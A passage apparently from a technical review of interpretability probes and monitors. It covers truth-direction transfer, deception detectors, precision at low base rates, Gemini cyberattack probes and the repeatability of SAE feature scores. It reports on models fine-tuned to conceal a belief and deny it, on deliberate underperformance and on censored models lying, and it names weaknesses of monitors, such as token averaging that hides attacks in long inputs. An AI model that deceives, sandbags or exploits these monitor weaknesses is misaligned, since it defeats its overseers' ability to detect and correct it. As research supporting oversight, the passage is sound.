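Ying and colleagues also show why plain cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer. Activations vary a lot along some dimensions and hardly vary along others, and a difference between two probes has little effect along the dimensions that hardly vary. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The plain cosine similarity is −0.8. If we weight each coordinate by its variance, the similarity becomes (1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09), or 0.83. In their experiments,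 the weighted version explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the plain version.

This close fit is not very surprising, because the weighted similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test inputs. A probe will do well if its scores closely match those of the test dataset's own, nearly perfect probe. Still, the comparison weakens any argument that infers separate representations of truth from low plain cosine similarities.

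### Removing clues from the labels

Another response to poor transfer is to change the training labels so that accidental clues no longer predict them. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They appended "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained probes to predict whether the appended word was the right verdict. Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones were followed by "True", and the rest by "False", so an answer's length or style alone did not predict the label. The probes were small neural networks, trained on one trivia dataset and tested on two others, HaluEval and PopQA. The table compares their AUROC with that of probes trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels.

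| Model | HaluEval, new labels | HaluEval, ordinary labels | PopQA, new labels | PopQA, ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Probes trained on the new labels did better in five of the six comparisons. On the training dataset, probes trained on the ordinary labels did better in two of the three models, as one would expect if they relied on clues specific to that dataset. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

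Even with this design, a neural network probe can take a shortcut by combining a clue, such as answer length, with the appended word. Suppose 70% of correct answers are short and 70% of wrong ones are long. A probe that accepts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones will be right 70% of the time without any information about truth. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might be doing something like this. A linear probe can't combine the two by itself, so its results are cleaner evidence. The linear method that did best on the training dataset had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.70 on the two new datasets, which suggests that a real but weak signal carries over.

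### One direction or several

The evidence allows three readings. The first is that models have no general truth direction, only separate ones for separate tasks. Azizian and colleagues' failed transfers and Armstrong and colleagues' nearly orthogonal directions support this reading. But in its strict form, it can't explain probes that transfer almost perfectly from definitions to facts about the world. Such a probe was trained only on definitions, so it can't be a sum of separate directions for both.

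On the second reading, a general truth direction exists, but narrow training misses it by picking up local clues. The toy example works this way, and so do the city probes that transfer to negations once the tester moves to a later layer. Bao and colleagues' results on exam questions also fit this reading, as does the benefit of removing clues from the labels. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer to new tasks, so Azizian and colleagues' six training datasets may have been too few.

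Ying and colleagues propose the third reading, that models have several truth directions, some broad and some narrow. Their best evidence comes from deleting directions. When they removed all linear information about one type of truth, new probes for the other types still worked perfectly on the types they were trained on. This could not happen if all types relied on one shared direction. These probes transferred to some of the remaining types and failed on others. In a separate experiment, they removed the directions that worked on all domains, then found others that were accurate on one domain and near chance on the rest.

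The third reading fits the most results, but it is also the hardest to refute, because some mixture of broad and narrow directions could explain almost any pattern of transfer. It would be more useful if it predicted which new tasks a given probe will work on. The best predictor so far is the weighted similarity, but computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples of the new task, and anyone with those examples can measure the transfer directly.

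### Changes within a conversation

A truth direction can reverse as a conversation proceeds, even when the model, layer and question stay the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no questions about basic facts. They read the activations at the answer so that they could compare "yes" and "no" for the same question. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, the direction ranked false answers above true ones.

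They therefore fitted a new direction on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the literally true answer as true. (Ying and colleagues did the reverse with their dishonest-person prompt, and also found a direction that fitted their labels.) The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model's side of the dialogue describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends with the model calling itself a god. Afterwards, the direction ranked false answers about chakras above true ones, while its ranking of basic science facts hardly changed. The model's own answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

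The direction seems to follow the role that the conversation gives the model. When two copies of the model argued about whether they were conscious, the ranking switched with the speaker. A story on a similar theme, openly presented as science fiction, had much less effect. The reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in one with 4 billion. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, with questions written for each. The true answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is also debatable, so the chakra conversation is better evidence.

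A possible explanation comes from Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model first memorised the facts and later developed a linear separation between true and false statements, because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict what came next. A direction learned for this purpose could plausibly shift in a conversation where false statements are the expected continuation.

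Role-play also causes errors in existing lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. That comparison is fairer because a probe can score well just by recognising the character if all the false answers come from the conspiracy theorist and all the true ones from an ordinary assistant.

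## Estimating reliability for the inputs a monitor will see

In most of the tests described so far, the researcher picked the inputs and could adjust the threshold after seeing the scores. Someone who uses a feature or probe to monitor live traffic has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives. Users choose the inputs, and the concept may appear only once in thousands of them.

### How many alerts are correct

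A monitor with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% will raise mostly false alarms if only one input in 10,000 contains the concept. Out of a million inputs, 100 contain the concept, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or 0.94%, are correct.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift that figure only to 0.99%. For half of the alerts to be correct, there can be at most 95 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless inputs. The false-positive rate therefore has to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500. Such a low rate is hard to demonstrate, because ruling out a higher one requires testing the monitor on about 32,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms.

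Whether 1% precision is good enough depends on what an alert triggers. If an alert blocks the user, about 99 of every 100 blocked users have done nothing wrong. If it only triggers a slower check, the monitor cuts the inputs to check from a million to about 10,000 and keeps 95 of the 100 real cases. If that second check has a sensitivity of 90%, a false-positive rate of 1%, and errors independent of the monitor's, about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so 46% of the final alerts are correct. If its errors overlap with the monitor's and it repeats a tenth of the false alarms, about 1,000 false alarms remain and only 8% of the final alerts are correct.

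### A threshold set on ordinary chat

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one of the best-known monitors of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They gave a language model the same factual statements with instructions to be either honest or dishonest, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the resulting activations. The monitor scores a response by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. The test datasets included short role-played scenarios, responses from models that deliberately underperform on tests, and two versions of a scenario in which a model playing a trading bot can lie about having used an insider tip.

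An earlier paper set its probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses and reported a sensitivity of at least 96%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the top 1% of individual token scores, pooled across the chat responses, instead of the top 1% of average scores per response. With the correct threshold, sensitivity fell to 73.2%.

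A small example shows how much the two rules can differ. Suppose that, of 100 harmless responses, 95 have 100 tokens each, all scoring below 0.2, and five have 5 tokens each, all scoring 0.6. The short responses supply only 25 of the 9,525 tokens, so the top 1% of tokens includes some from the long responses, and the threshold is below 0.2. The probe then flags all five short responses, so the false-positive rate per response is at least 5% instead of 1%.

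Cooney and colleagues later tested probes of this design on other models, retraining the probe for each model and setting the threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat. On models prompted to lie about trivia, the median AUROC was 0.91 and the median balanced accuracy was 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the sensitivity and the share of honest answers that the probe doesn't flag, so chance is 0.5. The team also fine-tuned 13 models to conceal something. One used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French but denied knowing the user's gender. On these models, the median AUROC fell to 0.75 and the median balanced accuracy to 0.52.

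A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate by only 4 percentage points. If the false-positive rate had stayed at 1%, the probe would have caught about 5% of the lies. Any detector with an AUROC of 0.75 has some threshold at which its balanced accuracy is at least 0.64, so much of the loss probably came from the choice of threshold. The probe did about as badly when a prompt told the model to conceal the user's gender, so the fine-tuning itself may not be the cause.

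Changing the threshold cannot fix a probe that has learned the wrong concept. In the role-play tests by von Klinski and colleagues, this design had an AUROC of 0.86 on Llama 3.3 70B when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant, but 0.44 when true and false answers both followed the same character's prompt. The team suspected that the probe partly tracked whether an answer followed instructions. They tested this with prompts that asked for the answer to a sum in square brackets, comparing right answers in round brackets with wrong answers in square brackets. The AUROC was 0.17, meaning the probe usually gave the higher honesty score to the wrong answer that followed the instruction.

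The training data may explain this. In that dataset, a true statement made after an instruction to be dishonest counts as deceptive, but it also disobeys the instruction. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including questions with instructions to answer wrongly. This probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on the same-character comparison and 1.00 on the brackets test. There are probably other confounders, though. On Gemma 4, a probe from another paper was nearly perfect on the brackets test and two similar tests, but had an AUROC of only 0.17 on the same-character comparison.

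### From short inputs to long ones

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is the most detailed public account of building a monitor for a commercial model. It describes probes, tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash, that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed.

The team chose each threshold on a validation set by minimising a weighted average of the error rates on different kinds of input. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, harmless requests outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1. Weighting the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic only ten times as heavily as the miss rate therefore means counting each miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

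Training on long inputs takes a lot of compute, so the team trained most probes on short prompts and checked whether they still worked on prompts that were mostly code and could reach a million tokens. The table shows the error rates at thresholds chosen on short prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
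| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Average with learned weights, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens almost completely hid attacks in long inputs. If 50 tokens score 5 and 900,000 tokens of code score −1, the average is −0.9997, almost the same as for code alone. Learned weights helped only a little. This design fired too rarely on long inputs, although the paper's text describes it as firing too often. Taking the maximum score caught nearly every attack in long inputs but raised many more false alarms, and the 10-token window was a good compromise. Training on long inputs worked about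 as well but cost 22 times as much.

Even on short prompts, the false-positive rate depends on who is using the model. The windowed probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but 6.7% of legitimate security questions. If security questions make up 1% of a customer's harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate is 0.76%; if they make up half, it is 3.7%. Estimating the rate for a new group of users therefore requires knowing the mix of inputs as well as the error rate on each kind.

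If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a false-positive rate of 0.7% would mean that only 1.3% of the windowed probe's alerts were correct. The team therefore tested a two-stage system that treats requests scoring below a lower threshold as harmless and those above an upper threshold as attacks, and asks a language model about the rest. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars were wide. Every classifier still missed some attacks from users deliberately trying to evade it.

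### Leaving out one dataset at a time

DeepMind's team could build test sets that resembled its own traffic. Researchers who have only public datasets can estimate the effect of unfamiliar inputs by leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which they train on all the datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) used this method for probes that detect malicious prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, with 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets.

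A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and an accuracy above 99% when all the datasets were mixed and a random fifth of the prompts was held out. When whole datasets were held out, five probe designs had average AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the midpoint of the probe's output range, accuracy across all the datasets was 77.5 to 82.1%. David and colleagues also found that ordinary typing errors can lower a probe's sensitivity.

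The probes failed almost completely on some datasets, which the averages don't show. All five designs flagged at least 97% of APIGen-MT, which contains only harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools. On another harmless dataset about tools, two designs flagged less than 1% and the other three flagged at least 78%. The probes may have learned to associate tools with attacks because much of the other text about tools in the training data came from attack datasets.

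A probe can still rank inputs well after a shift that makes its threshold useless. Suppose every prompt of a given kind gets the same score:

| | Harmless prompts | Malicious prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Dataset B | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Within each dataset the AUROC is 1, because every malicious prompt scores higher than every harmless one. But a threshold of 0.5 misses every malicious prompt in A and flags every harmless one in B. Shifting all of a dataset's scores by the same amount leaves its AUROC unchanged but can make a fixed threshold misclassify prompts. If we pool the two datasets, the AUROC drops to 0.75, because the malicious prompts in A score lower than the harmless ones in B. In one of the designs David and colleagues tested, the AUROC also dropped, from an average of 0.84 within datasets to 0.75 when they pooled them.

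A monitor's operator can partly correct the threshold without labels. When the concept is very rare, nearly every alert is false, so the share of traffic that triggers an alert nearly equals the false-positive rate. If alerts jump from 1% to 6% of traffic, the operator can raise the threshold until the share is back at 1%. A real increase in the concept would also produce more alerts, so someone should read a sample of them before the threshold is raised.

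Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the sensitivity. David and colleagues reset it on each unfamiliar dataset so that exactly 1% of harmless prompts exceeded it. The linear probe's sensitivity then averaged 39%, compared with 97% on familiar data, and ranged from 0.5% to 93.5% across the unfamiliar datasets. The best design averaged only 46%. A probe with an AUROC between 0.8 and 0.9 can therefore have very poor sensitivity at the low false-positive rates that monitors need.

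Leave-one-dataset-out testing can also overestimate reliability if the datasets overlap. *Latent Undertow* lists the same online collection as the source of two of its harmless datasets, both of Python programming tasks. When the researchers held out either one, the probes had probably trained on very similar prompts from the other, and accuracy on both was at least 99%. Holding out all datasets from the same source together would avoid this.

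### Choosing directions that transfer

If a probe ranks new data poorly, the probe itself has to change. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried restricting which parts of the activations a probe can use. They trained probes in Llama 3.1 8B on the role-playing dataset from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and tested them on three of the others. The AUROC was 0.87 on one version of the insider-trading scenario, 0.71 on the other, and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance.

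To test whether the activations contained a more useful signal, they computed principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. Probes trained on each target dataset, using only the first 100 components, had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information, but the probe trained on role-play had learned a direction that didn't transfer to the target datasets.

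They then searched for a better subset of the 100 components by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the role-play probe's AUROC on the target data. With 8 to 15 components on average, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.61 to 0.83 on underperformance. The search used labels from the target data, so these figures are an upper bound on what someone could achieve without such labels.

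The practical method needs no target data. A language model reads the training examples that score highest and lowest on each component, describes the contrast between them, and rates how likely that contrast is to carry over to other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components reached 0.88 on the harder insider-trading dataset, closing 78% of the gap to the upper bound, but only 0.66 on underperformance, closing 25%. Choosing the 19 components with the most variation did much worse on both. These results come from one model and one training dataset. They also cover only how well the probe ranks examples, so a monitor would still need a threshold that works on the new data.

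### No verified examples of deception

Ordinary traffic can supply plenty of harmless inputs for measuring the false-positive rate. Measuring sensitivity requires real examples of the concept, and nobody has a verified sample of deception by models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this lack of examples is now the main obstacle to progress. They focus on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve something.

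Their first difficulty is telling strategic deception from a learned reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice may only have learned a response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe something false. To show that a model has a strategy, researchers need to change the situation, for example what the other party already believes, and see whether the model's behaviour adapts.

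A second difficulty is that most existing tests involve role-play, and a model that recognises the fiction may not be trying to mislead anyone. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, as if writing fiction. When asked who would most likely write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading scenario has the same weakness because its prompt also gives the model a character to play.

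Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, telling a model to stop role-playing nearly always ended the roles in MASK. Gemini's claim to be Qwen is false but may be sincere, in which case a perfect lie detector would not fire.

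These problems can make a measured sensitivity meaningless. Suppose 80 of 100 responses labelled deceptive are role-play and 20 are real attempts to mislead. A probe that fires on all the role-play and nothing else has a measured sensitivity of 80% but misses every real attempt.

One option is to test a probe on falsehoods instead of deception. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a character, because the user receives false information either way. Anyone can check these labels, and they suit a monitor meant to protect users from falsehoods. But a high score on such a test doesn't show that the probe can detect an intention to deceive.

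Another approach is to use the model's written reasoning as evidence. Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the reasoning of their fine-tuned models showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected tasks unlike those used in training. One set of models acted on their trained belief about the user's gender in 78% of such tasks, and a related set in 60%. This evidence is better than that from most earlier tests, but it leaves out any deception that a model doesn't write down. It also favours detectors that read the reasoning, which may partly explain why a language model that read it had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The method is also circular, as the team acknowledges, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method has already detected.

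Naturally occurring falsehoods avoid some of this. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models, for example, often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests without being told to, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge. Asking a censored model to judge its own answers worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model, and linear probes trained on unrelated data were about as accurate. These lies are more realistic than role-played ones, but they may still be trained reflexes. The researchers also chose the 100 of 960 questions that drew the least accurate answers, so the results don't show how well a detector would work on everyday questions.

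A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they point out that nobody can currently test it. They are more hopeful about studying models that take actions, such as software agents, because an action can contradict what the model says.

How much the missing examples matter depends on how the detector is used. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible to use a detector as one auditing tool among several, but they think using it to support a confident statement about what a model believes is well beyond current methods. An auditor can benefit from a detector that responds to misbehaviour in general, since other evidence can confirm or dismiss each alert. But a statement such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model has a hidden goal" depends on the detector's sensitivity to lies that may be unlike any in the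 test set.

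## How much the score changes when the test is repeated

Repeating a test of a feature is likely to give a slightly different score, because the texts, the judge or the SAE itself may have changed. A score is repeatable if it stays about the same, and valid if it correctly measures how well the feature tracks the concept. A repeatable score can still be invalid. For example, the letter-matching rule that Bricken and colleagues used to label DNA makes the same mistakes every time. But if a feature's score varies widely between repeats, a single result is weak evidence about that feature, even if the test is accurate on average.

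### Sampling error

Suppose a feature fires on nine of ten test texts. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but a feature with a true sensitivity of 70% could easily have done as well by luck. The 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates *p* that are compatible with the result:

|0.9 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 10)

The two sides are equal at *p* = 0.60 and *p* = 0.98, so the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The more familiar method, which puts 0.9 in place of *p* on the right-hand side, gives an upper limit of 109%. If the feature fires on 90 of 100 texts, the interval narrows to 83%–94%. Both calculations assume the texts are independent. Ten texts that a language model wrote from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

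A paper can report a reliable average score for an SAE without having a reliable score for any one of its features. If 1,000 features each have a sensitivity of 90% and a researcher tests each on ten texts, the average will have a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

### Picking the best of many features

A second kind of error arises when researchers score many features and report the best. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, all unrelated to the concept and independent of one another, and we test each on 50 examples, half of which contain the concept. Whether a feature is right on each example is then a coin toss. The probability that a given feature gets at least 38 right is 0.000153, so we expect about 2.5 features (16,384 × 0.000153) to do so. For at least 39 right, the expected number is 0.74. The best feature will therefore usually get 38 or 39 right, and its accuracy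 will average about 77%.

An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if we chose the feature before seeing its score. If we chose it afterwards, the interval can miss the true accuracy. For 39 correct answers out of 50, the Wilson interval is 65% to 87%, but the true accuracy is 50%.

Selection also inflates the scores of features that do track the concept. If 1,000 features each have a true accuracy of 70%, the highest score among them on a 50-example test will be about 89%.

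Choosing the feature on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes this bias. On a fresh set, the accuracy of the best random feature will fall to about 50%. The threshold, the layer and the wording of the description also have to be fixed before the second test, because choosing the best of several versions also inflates the score. A larger search set reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 examples instead of 50, the best of the 16,384 random features would still have an accuracy of about 56%.

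### Four scores for descriptions

When researchers test features by the thousand, they usually have one language model write a description of each feature and another score it. Four scores are common:

- Simulation is the correlation between the activations that the judge predicts from the description and the actual ones, so 0 is chance.
- Detection is the whole-passage score that Paulo and colleagues used, expressed as the AUROC for telling passages that activate the feature from random passages that don't.
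- Fuzzing is their marked-token score, for which the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.
- Purity uses Puri and colleagues' ratings of passages, without the partial cases. It is the AUPRC when the feature's activation ranks the rest, so it is high if the strongest activations fall on passages with the concept.

Detection scores are often based on few judgements. If a judge answers only yes or no for ten passages of each kind, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05.

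### Repeating the test with one thing changed

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these four scores change when researchers make a different but equally reasonable choice somewhere in the process. They used SAEs for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They varied one factor at a time:

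- the corpus, which was the Pile (a mixed collection on which both SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub;
- the random draw of example passages, with five draws of ten passages from each feature's strongest 100;
- the model that wrote the description, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording of the description, with three paraphrases of each original.

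To measure agreement, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features reflects lasting differences in their scores, and the variance within features reflects how much each feature's score changes between repeats. If features differ with a standard deviation of 0.10 and repeats of one feature differ with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8. By convention, values above 0.75 are considered good and values below 0.5 poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when the true value is close to zero.

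| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Random draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Describing model | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Describing model | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
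| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Agreement was poor for every score when the corpus or the sample drawn changed, but mostly good when only the wording changed, except for fuzzing. The same model wrote and judged the paraphrases, which may have raised agreement. With GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, the ICC on Pythia stayed at 0.80 or above for simulation and detection but fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

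When features were ranked by simulation, detection or purity, the top ten from two draws typically had at most about one feature in common, which is close to what random lists would share. When they were ranked by fuzzing, the lists shared two or three. After a paraphrase, the top ten by detection on Pythia kept about nine of the same features.

A feature's score can change even when its description barely does. For one Pythia feature, all five draws gave nearly the same description, about algebraic equations or expressions. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

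Van der Ben and colleagues add that mean scores looked stable while individual scores changed. This is true of detection, where the mean on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across draws. The mean simulation score on Pythia also moved fairly little across corpora, from 0.57 to 0.71, but in their table it ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws. With independent random draws for more than 150 features, a mean should move by only 0.02 or 0.03. The means for Apertus also rose and fell in the same order as those for Pythia, and so did the means for purity. Something common to all features in a draw must therefore have changed, perhaps the passages used for scoring.

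These shifts in the mean lower the ICC, but they can't explain all of the disagreement. The measured ICC for simulation on Pythia was −0.02. Based on the means and standard deviations in the table, it would have been about 0.56 if only the means had shifted and every feature had kept its place relative to the others.

### A specific feature or a noisy score

A feature's score may differ between corpora because the feature itself behaves differently in them, as the BERT neurons did. A description based on Wikipedia text may therefore score differently on Wikipedia than on computer code. The descriptions of one Pythia feature were about infections and bacteria on three corpora and computer viruses on GitHub, and both interpretations may well be right.

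Van der Ben and colleagues treat any disagreement caused by the draw, the describing model or the wording as noise, because those choices are arbitrary. Disagreement between corpora, however, could be either noise or specialisation. To tell the two apart, they compare the Pile with C4, which they regard as similar general web text. If specialisation explained the disagreement, scores on these two corpora should agree. They report that agreement remained poor, and conclude that much of the disagreement between corpora is noise too.

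The reasoning is sound, but the Pile also contains code, scientific papers and court opinions, so a feature could behave differently on it than on C4. The overlap cited for the two top-ten lists, 0.68 times the chance level, is also the figure in the paper's table for all four corpora together on Pythia, so the overlap for this pair alone is unclear. Two separate samples from one corpus would be a better test. The five draws come close to that, because all the examples come from the Pile, and agreement was poor there too.

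### What a low intraclass correlation means

The ICC can also be low because the features hardly differ. If repeated scores for one feature still have a standard deviation of 0.05, but the standard deviation between features is only 0.02, the ICC falls from 0.8 to 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.0025), or 0.14, even though the measurement is no noisier than before. The ICC therefore depends on which features are tested, just as precision depends on the base rate.

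Detection scores differed little between features. Within any one draw, their standard deviation was about 0.05, which is how much a score changes when the judge changes one answer. A feature's score also typically changed by about 0.05 from draw to draw. These changes were small, but the ICC of 0.18 on Pythia means that the test still couldn't rank these features. Simulation's low ICC reflects large errors, since its scores often changed by several tenths.

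Choosing the ten best features requires a high ICC, but checking whether a feature scores above 0.6 requires knowing how much its score varies between repeats. Reporting the standard deviation of repeated scores along with the ICC would serve both purposes. Using 100 test passages of each kind instead of ten would also cut the sampling error in detection to about a third, which might reveal real differences between features.

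The average detection scores are also low, between about 0.6 and 0.7. The judge did only somewhat better than chance, perhaps because each passage was only 32 tokens long, so the test could do little to separate good descriptions from bad ones. The study is strong evidence against trusting a single run of this procedure, but it doesn't show that a larger test would be equally unstable.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on several random draws before interpreting the scores in a comparison between SAEs. They treat an ICC below 0.5, or a top-ten overlap below twice the chance level, as a warning. The algebra feature shows that checking whether the descriptions stay similar can't replace repeating the evaluation.

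### Training the SAE again

All of these repeats test the same feature. But an SAE starts from random weights, so retraining it with a different random seed can produce a different dictionary, which may not contain that feature.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how many features two such autoencoders (SAEs) share. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so they paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,072 features each, trained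 on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who relied on such a feature and then retrained the SAE would probably have to find a new detector.

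Later studies measured recurrence over more runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and, for each feature, counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, comparing only decoder directions. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs for each of three values of *k*, the number of features allowed to be active at once.

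| Study | Model | Entries in the SAE | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% in one other run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% in one other run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, *k* = 64 | 16,384 | 52% in at least 95% of other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, *k* = 64 | 8,192 | 64% in both other runs |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, *k* = 128 | 8,192 | 56% in both other runs |
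| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, *k* = 256 | 8,192 | 3% in both other runs |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. Paulo and Belrose's rule is the strictest, since it also requires the encoders to match. The 3% figure is low partly because it includes features that rarely or never fired, but even among the others, only about 16% recurred.

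Recurrence fell as *k* rose in all three studies. A higher *k* may therefore reduce misses, as the earlier evidence suggests, but also make features less likely to recur when the SAE is retrained. Recurrence also depended on the type of SAE. In GPT-2, almost all features recurred in the older design, which penalises activity instead of fixing *k*, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training helped only up to a point. With *k* = 64, about 8% of features still appeared in almost no other run after ten billion tokens.

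Features with similar directions can still fire on different tokens, because the encoder determines when a feature fires. Lim and colleagues compared the activations of matched features on the same tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 at the two lower values of *k*, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. If the features were either on or off, and equally rare, a correlation of 0.90 would mean that about nine in ten firings coincided. A recurring feature is therefore likely to have roughly the same error rates in the new SAE, though a tenth of its firings may differ.

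They also found that a classifier could predict from a single run which features would recur. It used six statistics from one SAE and reached an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what the team had expected.

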